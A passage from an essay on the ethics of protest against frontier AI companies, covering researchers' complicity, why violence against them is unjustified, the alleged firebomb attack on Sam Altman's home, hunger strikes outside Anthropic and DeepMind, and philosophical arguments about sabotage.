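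Hattle and Fameli were under Microsoft's authority, as Walzer's strikers were under GM's, but they were protesting against harm to other people, not their own treatment. American labour law protects such protesters less. In a separate case, a lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces that law, advised that Microsoft could lawfully fire two workers who had organised a protest about Gaza. The lawyer's reason, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*, was that the event was not clearly enough tied to their work. An Anthropic engineer who sat down in the lobby to protest against superintelligence could face the same objection.

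Employees may also have lawful means that outsiders lack. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that about 1,200 people at Google DeepMind's London office were preparing to vote on a union in December 2026. The organisers' main concern is military use of the company's AI, and they want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. A similar right could cover work on recursive self-improvement. A DeepMind researcher who wanted to occupy the office should therefore support the union first. She would have a much better case for a sit-in if the union won the vote and Google then refused to bargain.

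## Are AI researchers complicit, and may protesters target them?

AI companies couldn't build anything dangerous without the researchers who train and test their models. If a company wrongs people by exposing them to a substantial risk of death, its staff may share the responsibility. But even if they do, that isn't enough to determine what protesters may do to them.

### Two accounts of complicity

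Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others also bring about. It is puzzling in large projects, where one person's work often makes little difference. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed home. If each airman were responsible only for the difference he made, hardly anyone would be responsible for the firestorm. Kutz concluded that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part did not change the result.

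On Kutz's account, an AI engineer who knowingly helps to build a model that puts everyone at risk is accountable for that risk, even if she joined the project to cure diseases. Her position is like that of a ferry crew who agree to take a short cut through a minefield. They all hope to arrive safely, but they still share responsibility for the risk to the passengers.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a way to grade complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They consider how bad the main wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. They also ask how responsible she is for her contribution, which depends on what she knew and how freely she acted. Their rough formula is:

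blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can measure these things precisely, but the formula still implies that someone who couldn't have known what she was contributing to is not to blame at all, because responsibility multiplies both parts. It also implies that someone who dislikes the project can still be to blame for helping it.

The table shows how these grades apply to four people at a frontier AI company if the risk is substantial. Otherwise, there may be no wrong for them to be complicit in.

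| | Contribution | Knowledge | Shared purpose | Complicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides what to build and how fast | High | Full | Fully responsible, as a leader rather than an accomplice |
| Capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful | Direct, and large if she is senior | High, or she could easily find out | Usually strong | High |
| Safety researcher | Mixed, since her work may reduce the danger but also help the company to release models | High | Partial, since she may want the company to slow down | Low to moderate |
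| Office cleaner | Remote | Often little | None | Negligible |

Job titles are only a rough guide to complicity. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, and some capabilities researchers work on minor features. But employees differ enough in their complicity that a protester who shouts "murderer" at everyone leaving the building is being unfair to most of them.

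### What researchers say in their defence

Many researchers would say that if they refused the work, someone else would do it. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist in this position, who could take a job in a weapons laboratory or leave it to someone more enthusiastic. For the best AI researchers the claim is often false, because companies wouldn't pay them millions of dollars a year if they were easy to replace. Where it is true, resigning would achieve little, but the researcher isn't necessarily innocent, since on Kutz's account she is accountable for what she joins in doing. The defence works best for employees such as cleaners, who bear little responsibility for the research anyway.

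Safety researchers can add that AI companies need employees who take the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, for example, leads safety research at Anthropic even though he thinks the risk is high. If everyone who shared his fears resigned, less worried people would oversee the next model. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic.

Lepora and Goodin discuss a similar dilemma among aid workers. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, men who had led the killing controlled many of the refugee camps and took some of the aid. Some agencies left, while others stayed because families would have gone hungry without aid. Lepora and Goodin think that a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to stay, if she does enough good there. A safety researcher who relies on this argument should be able to name a decision her team changed and say what would make her resign. If her main effect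 is to reassure customers and regulators, she is probably making the danger worse.

Other researchers believe that the benefits of AI outweigh the risk. Their own estimates provide a simple test. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then cost 60 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than:

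60,000,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

So a researcher who puts the risk at 10% can't defend haste by pointing to the benefits, unless she thinks another year of safety work would barely reduce that risk. If she puts it at one in 10,000, she can, because on these assumptions even eliminating the risk wouldn't be worth a year's delay. Anyone who shares the 70% estimate attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI can hardly use this defence. Although the calculation leaves out consent and future generations, a researcher who has studied the evidence honestly and reached a low estimate deserves little blame, even if she turns out to be wrong.

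### Blame and liability to harm

If a capabilities researcher has no good defence, people may blame her, but whether anyone may harm her is a separate question. Philosophers say someone is liable to harm if, because of how she has acted, harming her to prevent a threat would not wrong her. In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan based liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat. The harm must also be necessary to stop the threat and proportionate to the person's responsibility for it.

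Someone can be liable to be harmed without being blameworthy. McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. She has done nothing blameworthy, but McMahan thinks that if one of them must be harmed, it should be her, because she chose to drive a car that might endanger people. Someone can also be blameworthy without being liable. A retired executive who once recklessly built a dangerous model may deserve severe blame, but he isn't liable to be harmed if harming him would prevent nothing.

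Liability also depends on how seriously the protest would harm the researcher. A researcher who is helping to endanger people might be liable to lose a morning's work but not to be injured.

### Why self-defence doesn't justify violence

A bystander may shoot a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd, but this doesn't show that self-defence permits violence against the people building AI. The gunman case has several features that the AI case lacks, even for someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone.

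Unlike a gunman about to fire, AI researchers are not about to kill anyone, because the feared catastrophe depends on systems that don't exist yet and on many decisions that people can still change. A frightened person could reply that it may be too late to act once the danger is imminent. Even if that is true, she would need good reason to think that violence would work and that nothing else could.

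Shooting the gunman stops him from firing, but hurting an AI researcher or executive would not stop AI development. Thousands of people in several countries know how to do the work, and a company can appoint a new chief executive within days. An attack would probably make the companies more secretive and discredit people who want regulation. Someone who believes extinction is 99% likely has even more reason to avoid such an attack, because she thinks humanity badly needs that regulation.

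The bystander can see the gun, but informed people disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. A protester's evidence can justify a short, open blockade, which people can recover from if she is wrong, but not killing or maiming someone.

Researchers also share responsibility for the danger with investors, chip makers, customers and politicians, so no single researcher is like the gunman. If one researcher refused to do her job, someone else would do it. That hardly excuses her, but it is a good reason to think that attacking her would be useless.

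Finally, there is no time to call the police before the gunman fires, but legislators and courts have time to restrict AI companies. Even if they refuse, a violent activist doesn't gain the authority to use force in their place. In 1994 Paul Hill murdered a doctor who performed abortions, and the doctor's escort, in Florida. He said he was defending unborn children, and he was entirely sure of it. If certainty and official inaction were enough to justify killing, Hill could have claimed the same justification.

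These objections apply to violence against chief executives as well as junior staff. Violence also threatens people who make no decisions about AI, such as guards, neighbours and children.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a firebomb set fire to a gate at Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The authorities allege that he threw it, and that within an hour he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Nobody was injured. The state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and destroying property with explosives.

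Investigators say he was carrying a manifesto about extinction that also threatened Altman. In it, he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example".

These are allegations, and he has pleaded not guilty. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had telephoned his hotel and who they suspected might be a co-conspirator. After a court appearance on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*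 (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet ruled on what he did or on his state of mind.

Whoever threw the firebomb acted wrongly, but the suspect's state of mind affects how much anyone can learn from the case. If prosecutors are right, fear of extinction helped motivate a planned attempt to kill. If he was psychotic, the attack is weaker evidence of what that fear leads other people to do.

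Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both said he had never been a member. But he had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said that he had posted 34 messages over about two years and that none was an explicit call to violence. The Associated Press reported, however, that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". According to Stop AI, he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there several months before the attack.

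The attack also took up lawful campaigners' time. Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American organisation was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She told Goldman that she had to divide her attention between that work and questions about a man who, as far as she knew, had little to do with her group.

### Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Five months earlier, Stop AI had feared violence from one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reproduces the group's statement. According to the statement, Kirchner assaulted a colleague for refusing him access to the group's money, and his talk of giving up non-violence made the colleague fear he might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees. The group expelled him, kept him away from the money and told the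 police. On 21 November 2025, members found his home unlocked and empty, and they warned the major AI companies. He missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

City Journal wrote that Kirchner had wanted to buy a weapon with the group's money, whereas Stop AI reported only the victim's fear that he might obtain one. Police said callers had reported that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. But Stop AI said it was unaware of any specific threat, and City Journal said it was unclear whether a man making threats near one of the offices was Kirchner. None of these sources reported that he attacked anyone at an AI company.

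Nobody in Stop AI had seen him since, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). At a press conference before her trial, Wynd Kaufmyn turned to the camera and begged him to get in touch.

Stop AI was right to report Kirchner, one of its founders, to the police and to warn the companies it opposes, even though doing so embarrassed the group. His case also shows that those companies' employees can't rely entirely on a group's promise of non-violence, since Stop AI had made one.

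### Letters, leaflets, names and homes

Protesters may try to persuade researchers without first showing that the researchers are liable to be harmed. An open letter to a company's staff is the easiest approach to defend, because staff can read it, answer it or ignore it. Handing out leaflets outside the office is nearly as easy to defend, provided that employees can refuse one and walk on. A protester who follows an employee down the street after she has refused is doing more than offering reasons.

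Naming people needs more care. Chief executives make the most important decisions and speak for their companies in public, so protesters may criticise them by name. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's defence team served Altman with a subpoena onstage at a San Francisco theatre. This may have embarrassed him, but it concerned his public role. Senior researchers who publicly defend their work can also expect public replies. A junior engineer has much less power and no security guards, and naming her adds little to an argument about what her employer should do.

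Nobody should publish home addresses, even a chief executive's, because a protester who publishes an address can't control who uses it. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses, ABC7 San Francisco reported.

Picketing a researcher's home is very hard to justify, even if the picket is silent. The researcher can't easily get away from it, her family and neighbours have done nothing to deserve it, and protesters can say what they need to say outside her office. In 1988 the US Supreme Court upheld a Wisconsin town's ban on picketing individual homes, after opponents of abortion had gathered outside a doctor's house. Since the attack on Altman's home, people who work in AI have had more reason to fear strangers outside their own.

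### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences was a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. In 1997 a television documentary showed its workers hitting beagles, which gave its critics evidence of real cruelty. Two years later, activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty to close the company. They targeted its staff and the banks, insurers, suppliers and customers that dealt with it. Some campaigners threatened individuals and spread false accusations about them. In February 2001 masked men beat the managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home.

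Under this pressure, banks and insurers abandoned the company, and the British government had to arrange banking and insurance for it. But the company survived, Parliament passed new laws to protect animal research, and courts in Britain and the United States sent leading activists to prison. In 2009 an English court sentenced seven people to between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. The campaign ended in 2014, when the laboratories were still operating.

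This model was wrong mainly because it terrorised people, many of whom had only a slight connection to the cruelty. Its failure to close the company isn't enough reason for an AI protester to reject it, since it came close. A clerk at an insurance company has about as much responsibility for animal experiments as an office cleaner has for superintelligence. The activists treated almost any link to Huntingdon as a reason to put pressure on someone. AI companies have so many customers and suppliers that a campaign against them that did the same could find a link to nearly everyone.

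The campaign is also a warning to people who would never attack anyone themselves. American prosecutors convicted six activists in 2006, partly over a website that published targets' personal details and reported approvingly on crimes against them. A campaigner who tells an angry audience where to find someone shares responsibility for what they do next, even if she never meets the attacker.

### What movements owe for their rhetoric

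Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, blames violence partly on what she calls doomer rhetoric. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even without an explicit call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, answered that people too easily confuse groups that want a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment.

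Weiss-Blatt's account is plausible, but two troubled men can't show how often the rhetoric has this effect. And a warning can be true even if it might provoke someone. AI companies have warned of extinction too, and Altman wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", the Associated Press reported. Campaigners can keep warning about extinction, but they should be accurate about the odds. If a group says that extinction is 99% certain and only a few years away, a desperate person may conclude that he has nothing to lose.

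Campaigners should also be careful how they describe the people they oppose. In September 2024 Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, wrote that if people treated AI developers as their recklessness deserved, "many would have a bullet put through their head", according to Techdirt. That is indefensible, especially from a leader of a group that promises non-violence. Stop AI's claim that OpenAI is trying to murder everyone is less extreme, but it also describes people who mostly hope to do good as would-be murderers. At Kaufmyn's press conference, the AI researcher David Krueger said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", Gazetteer SF reported. He was calling for non-violent action, but someone who took the image literally might think self-defence justified violence.

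Lepora and Goodin's grades of complicity apply to movements as well as to researchers. A group that sincerely condemns violence may still contribute to an attack, without sharing the attacker's purpose, if it knows some listeners are close to violence and keeps telling them that AI developers are murderers. Its duty is greater when it has had a warning, as Stop AI did after Kirchner's outburst.

Movements can also give frightened people something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made non-violent organising more important, because organising gives people an alternative to violence. This is a reasonable hope, though her group had offered Kirchner that alternative for more than a year. When someone asks on a forum whether he may talk about violence, banning him is not enough. A volunteer can't be sure whether he is dangerous, but she can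 explain why violence would be wrong and wouldn't work, ask if he is all right, and tell someone if his reply worries her.

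## When is a hunger strike justified?

A hunger striker outside an AI company doesn't stop anyone from working and usually breaks no law. But she puts pressure on people who may sincerely disagree with her, and she risks permanent injury or death. Anyone judging the strike has to decide whether her suffering gives anyone a reason to do what she asks, and whether she should be doing this to herself.

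### How a hunger strike puts pressure on people

Anyone can say they are afraid of AI, but someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to endure weeks without food. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, wanted people to see that he meant what he said. "We are in an emergency," he wrote on the third day. "Let us act as if this emergency is real."

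A hunger striker can also try to trouble the consciences of particular people. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025) describes a video call in which Reichstadter retold the biblical story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if ten righteous people lived there. He wanted to see whether there were "10 people of integrity at Anthropic".

A third kind of pressure is the threat of bad publicity. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026, said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*).

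A hunger strike works best against someone who is responsible for keeping the striker alive. In July 1909 Marion Wallace Dunlop, a campaigner for women's votes, refused food in a London prison, and the government released her after 91 hours because it didn't want her to die in its custody. Anthropic doesn't hold strikers in custody, so if one collapsed on the pavement outside, many people would blame him rather than the company.

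### The strikes against AI companies

Four people have held the main hunger strikes against AI companies.

| Striker | Place and start | Main demand | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco, 1 September 2025 | Stop endangering lives, or explain to his face why not | 30 days | Apparently no meeting |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London, early September 2025 | A public promise to halt if the other major companies agree to | About a week | Stopped on doctors' advice |
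| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London, early September 2025 | An end to the race to build uncontrollable AI | Longer than Trazzi's, shorter than Reichstadter's | No known concession |
| Elliot Callender | Anthropic, San Francisco, 23 November 2026 | Any one of eight conditions | Tenth day on 2 December 2026 | Still under way on that date |

On his first day, Reichstadter left a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the guard in the lobby. He wanted Amodei to stop the company's dangerous work, use its resources to end the global race, and explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he said in Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*. He had also fasted for 14 days in 2022 to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

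Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, asked for much less. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduced his opening statement, which asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop. Sheremet, who had joined him outside the building, kept fasting. He had said in advance that he would fast for one to three weeks.

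Callender, who is 22, told people exactly what would end his strike. TechSpot lists his eight conditions:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, explaining why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources or resist being shut down.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
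3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses its executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.
5. He decides that he could use his time better, for example by working on ways to improve human cognition.
6. Someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
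8. His health falls below limits he has set.

Only the first two are up to Anthropic, and the second would more or less end its business. The last four give him ways to stop without feeling he has surrendered, but they aren't demands.

Another protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. Davis reported that several supporters sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving, and that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Callender was still there on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

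### Is it coercion?

Critics of hunger strikes think the striker acts like a man who tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she leaves. He is trying to control her, even though he threatens only himself. The striker tries to make one of the company's options unbearable, although she leaves it available, unlike protesters who block an employee's way through a door.

Gandhi, who fasted many times, took this worry seriously. In 1924 he wrote that a person may fast only "against a lover, not to extort rights but to reform him". His example was a son who fasts because his father drinks. He would not fast against General Dyer, who had ordered the massacre of unarmed Indians at Amritsar in 1919, because Dyer regarded him as an enemy. A father who loves his son may see the fast as a plea to become a better man, whereas an enemy can only give in to it or ignore it.

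But affection can make a fast harder to resist. In 1918 Gandhi fasted to keep striking mill workers in Ahmedabad from giving up. He was also a friend of the mill owners, and they agreed to a settlement within days. He later admitted that this friendship was a grave defect in the fast, because the owners could hardly help being influenced by it. His rule therefore doesn't reliably separate persuasion from coercion.

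Gandhi's most famous fast is more troubling. In August 1932 the British government gave India's "untouchables", now usually called Dalits, separate electorates, so they could choose some representatives without the votes of other Hindus. B. R. Ambedkar, their most prominent leader, had fought for this. Gandhi believed it would split Hindu society permanently, and on 20 September, while in prison, he began a fast to the death. If he had died, Dalits in villages across India could have faced revenge. Four days later Ambedkar signed an agreement that gave up the separate electorates in return for about twice as many reserved seats. He later called the fast "the worst form of coercion against a helpless people".

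Gandhi said he was appealing to the consciences of higher-caste Hindus, and some did open their temples to Dalits during the fast. But Ambedkar was the one who had to concede, and Dalits would have suffered most if he had refused. It therefore helps to judge whether a fast is coercive by asking who would have to concede and what would happen to them if they refused.

By this test the AI strikes are barely coercive. Anthropic is rich, and the strikers are little known and have no mass following, so the company can refuse their demands and expect some awkward headlines. There is still some danger, because somebody might take revenge on its staff if a striker died. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, a striker should say clearly that she does not want revenge.

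A company can't love a striker in the way Gandhi's rule requires, but its leaders and employees have consciences. Trazzi had friends at DeepMind, so he came closest to meeting the rule literally. I think the more useful part of the rule is that the person addressed must already accept the principle the striker appeals to. Amodei and Hassabis both signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a striker can ask them to live up to it. She could not ask that of an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary.

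But even a weak threat is a poor way to decide policy. Suppose a woman with a dying daughter sat down beside Callender and refused to eat until Anthropic developed medical AI faster. The company couldn't satisfy them both, and how long each could go without food wouldn't determine who was right. Fasting for something the company arguably owes its critics anyway, such as an explanation, is easier to defend than fasting for a particular decision about AI.

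### Self-harm and autonomy

Many people object to hunger strikes mainly because strikers harm themselves. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in 1981, one after only 46 days. Callender said on his third day that he could go 40 days or more. Serious harm can come much sooner, and eating again after a long fast can be fatal without medical care.

The usual defense of a hunger strike is that a competent adult may decide what to do with her own body. She may climb dangerous mountains, give a kidney to a stranger or refuse an operation that would save her life. This is a good reason for the police not to remove a striker and force-feed her. But it doesn't show that she is right to starve herself, and she may have children or parents who will suffer because of her choice.

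A striker might add that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth one life. This argument is harder to dismiss than the same argument for violence, because the constraint that forbids killing a security guard doesn't forbid her from sacrificing her own life. But she has no more basis for estimating the effect of her death than a blockader has for estimating the effect of blocking a door. She would also give up everything else she could have done, which for a 22-year-old could include decades of campaigning against AI.

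Someone who believes that everyone will soon die may stop caring about her own future, and others can find it hard to tell whether she is refusing food out of principle or despair. An appeal to her autonomy succeeds only if the choice is really hers and she is well enough to make it.

A hunger strike with no end date poses a serious dilemma. The striker can't credibly threaten to die without being willing to, and anyone who is willing should probably not be striking. This doesn't affect someone like Sheremet, who announced a limit and so wasn't threatening to die. Two weeks without food still shows that a person is sincere.

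### What doctors, organisers and the company owe a striker

The World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' organisations, set out doctors' duties in its Declaration of Malta, adopted in 1991 and last revised in 2017. It was written mainly with prisoners in mind, but most of it applies on a pavement too. A doctor should:

- find out whether the striker is competent, and explain the likely effects on her health
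- talk to her in private, to check that nobody is pressing her to fast
- ask her every day whether she wants to continue, and what she wants done if she can no longer say
- respect an informed and voluntary refusal of food or treatment, and never take part in force-feeding

If the striker loses consciousness and has left no instructions, the doctor should act in her best interests, which will normally mean treating her. If she recovers and refuses food again, the doctor should respect her refusal. The doctor should also follow valid instructions she gave in advance, unless there is reason to think she gave them under pressure or would have changed her mind. A doctor who can't in good conscience follow them should transfer her care to one who can.

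Organisers have a different duty, because a striker may listen to them when she wouldn't listen to a doctor. They shouldn't ask anyone to fast or treat the longest fast as the most admirable. A sign that counts the days, like the ones Reichstadter and Callender displayed, shows passers-by how long the striker has lasted, but it can also make stopping feel like failure. When Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, aged 71, told The SF Standard that she might fast in support of Reichstadter, a responsible organiser would have tried to talk her out of it.

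The company didn't ask anyone to starve, so it has no duty to grant the striker's demand. It should answer his letter, and if he collapses, its guards should call an ambulance, as anyone should. A company might reasonably worry that agreeing to meet one hunger striker would encourage others, but it could meet serious critics regularly, so that nobody had to stop eating to get a meeting. Amodei has said that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and it is reasonable to ask him to spend an hour explaining himself to someone who believes him.

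### Did the strikes achieve anything?

Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' fear of extinction, argued in September 2025 that their hunger strikes wouldn't work. He thought the public needed to hear that many scientists share this fear, and why, but a hunger strike shows only that one person is terrified. Samin accepted that hunger strikes can be powerful when people already find the demand legitimate and the target can grant it. But he thought a few outsiders couldn't make AI companies give up their central business this way, and might make their own views look more marginal.

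Trazzi replied that his own demand was modest and that journalists were already covering the strike. He returned to the argument a few months later with a 22-minute documentary. In the post announcing it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and to support from DeepMind employees.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he answered, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi called this exchange the documentary's main impact. Friends at DeepMind had sent him many comments about the film, so he assumed that colleagues had watched it and that it had put pressure on Hassabis or prompted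 the question.

That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The film had 87,000 views, and an interviewer at Davos could easily have thought of the question without it. Hassabis also promised less than Trazzi had asked for. He said he would probably support a pause if every country joined too, whereas Trazzi wanted the company to commit to pausing if its main competitors did. Still, Hassabis could agree to something close to Trazzi's demand without giving up anything immediately, while Anthropic could not have given a one-word yes to the demand that it stop its work.

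Samin's objection is strongest against a striker who offers only her fear. It is weaker if she uses the attention to direct people to better evidence, as Trazzi tried to do with the film. In March 2026 Trazzi also helped organise a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which he called the biggest AI safety protest in American history up to then, Futurism reported. Reichstadter took part. It is hard to know how many marchers came because of the hunger strikes, but a lawful march can attract people who would never fast.

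A climate hunger strike in Germany had a much clearer result. On 30 August 2021, young activists stopped eating in Berlin's government district. They wanted the three main candidates for chancellor to talk to them in public before the election on 26 September. Most dropped out over the following weeks. The last two, Henning Jeschke and Lea Bonasera, began refusing liquids as well, and on the day before the election Olaf Scholz, the Social Democrats' candidate, agreed to talk to them in public after the vote. They ended the strike, and he met them on 12 November, shortly before he became chancellor.

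The strikers got their conversation because Scholz could grant it quickly and easily, and because a death just before the election would have been terrible for him. Reichstadter made a similar request of Amodei and got nowhere, perhaps because Amodei doesn't need anyone's vote. The conversation with Scholz didn't produce the climate policies the activists wanted, and Jeschke and Bonasera went on to help found Last Generation, which blocked roads. Others shouldn't copy the strikers' tactic of refusing to drink. It can kill a person within days, and a politician who gives in at that point teaches the next group to go at least as far. In 2024, other climate hunger strikers in Berlin demanded a statement from Scholz. He refused, and they gave up after about three months.

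### Which strikes are defensible

A hunger strike is defensible only if the striker asks for something the addressee can do. Trazzi's request easily meets this standard, as does Reichstadter's request for an explanation. Callender's request for a treaty doesn't, because Anthropic can't ratify one. His request for a warning label is more reasonable than it sounds, because Anthropic has already told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. He is asking it to tell customers too, though in much blunter words than any company would choose.

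The striker must also choose freely and be competent to choose throughout the fast. Hunger can cloud her judgement just when she most needs it, so she should set a stopping point before she begins, as Sheremet did. Trazzi stopped when his doctors told him to, and said publicly that the movement would continue without his fast. Reichstadter's plan to fast until Amodei met him was much harder to defend, because it let a man who wasn't answering him determine when he would eat. Callender's health limits are a safeguard if they are strict enough and a doctor, rather than Callender himself, checks whether he has reached them.

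Finally, nobody should press others to join. Reichstadter's example inspired Trazzi, and there is nothing wrong with that, but it would be wrong to tell frightened young people that anyone who truly believed in the danger would stop eating.

These conditions make a strike less frightening to the company, since a striker who has promised to stop in time can't threaten it with her death. But they take away little of the reason to listen to her. Callender had shown he was sincere well before his tenth day, and another month without food would add far more to the risk to his life than to anyone's reasons for believing him.

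## Can damage to property be justified?

Someone who damages an AI company's property makes other people bear the losses from her protest, often acts in secret, and may do irreversible harm. The blockades and occupations at AI companies have so far done little or no damage. But some philosophers argue that sabotage can be justified even in a democracy, and in January 2026 arsonists who objected to AI's energy use cut off electricity to tens of thousands of Berlin homes.

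### The case for uncivil disobedience

Many defenders of civil disobedience think that in a reasonably just society only civil acts can be justified, which rules out sabotage. Lai (2019) argues in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* that this position is unstable. Its defenders usually say that people should obey the law because obedience serves something valuable, such as justice or the protection of people in danger. They add that a sit-in can be right when it serves that value better than obedience does. Lai replies that an uncivil act sometimes serves it better than either. For example, if people should obey the law because it protects them from grave danger, it is odd to forbid someone to disable a machine that is poisoning a town.

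Lai would allow damage only if it is necessary to deal with the wrong effectively and proportionate to how serious the wrong is. Who bears the harm also matters, since more of it may fall on people who are culpable for the wrong than on bystanders. This can favour sabotage over civil disobedience. For example, protesters who occupy a runway strand thousands of passengers, whereas damage to a polluter's machinery mostly harms the polluter.

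Candice Delmas goes further and argues that people can have a duty to disobey uncivilly. According to a review of her book *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she turns four familiar arguments for obeying the law into arguments for resisting injustice. The arguments appeal to duties to support just institutions, treat others fairly, rescue people from danger and respect fellow citizens' dignity. Someone protesting AI development would rely mainly on the duty to rescue, but that duty applies when people are in evident danger, and the danger from AI is disputed.

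In *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience* (2026), Delmas denies that there is a general moral right to uncivil disobedience, partly because it can burden other people more heavily than a sit-in does. A saboteur therefore has to defend her kind of act in her particular circumstances, including whether it is necessary, proportionate and likely to work. In a more critical review, *A Duty to Resist* (2022), Sevel objects that Delmas judges many real cases without studying their facts. He also rejects her assumption that it is easier to identify injustice than to say what justice is. That assumption is especially doubtful when the injustice depends on a disputed risk.

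The best-known case for sabotage is *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), by the Swedish climate activist Andreas Malm. Malm argues that peaceful climate protest has failed to stop new fossil fuel projects, and that earlier movements won partly because some of their members destroyed property. In *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?*, a debate with the writer Daniel Sherrell, he calls fossil fuels "projectiles fired into humanity" and says destroying them is self-defence.

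Malm also argues that saboteurs must not injure people and should target the luxuries of the rich before anything that poor people need. *On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2024) describes one of his examples, in which activists damaged SUVs in wealthy parts of Stockholm and left leaflets explaining why. Malm sees sabotage as an addition to a mass movement, not a replacement for one.

Malm's historical claims are open to challenge. *Is sabotage needed to save the Earth?*, a largely sympathetic review, finds several shortcomings in his case, and Scheuerman, in *How Not to Defend Blowing Up a Pipeline*, says Malm is unfair to non-violent protest. British suffragettes, for example, smashed windows and burned buildings, but they suspended that campaign when war broke out in 1914, and Parliament first gave some women the vote in 1918. Historians still argue about whether the damage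 helped. Malm can at least say that climate campaigners had tried lawful protest for decades before he wrote, whereas public protests against extinction from AI began only in 2023.

### Five conditions and an oil pipeline

*Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (Manson, 2024) compares sabotage to destroying an attacker's weapon and borrows five conditions from the ethics of war. It applies them to the case of Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who in 2017 claimed responsibility for damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline and its construction machinery.

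| Condition | What it requires | The pipeline |
|---|---|---|
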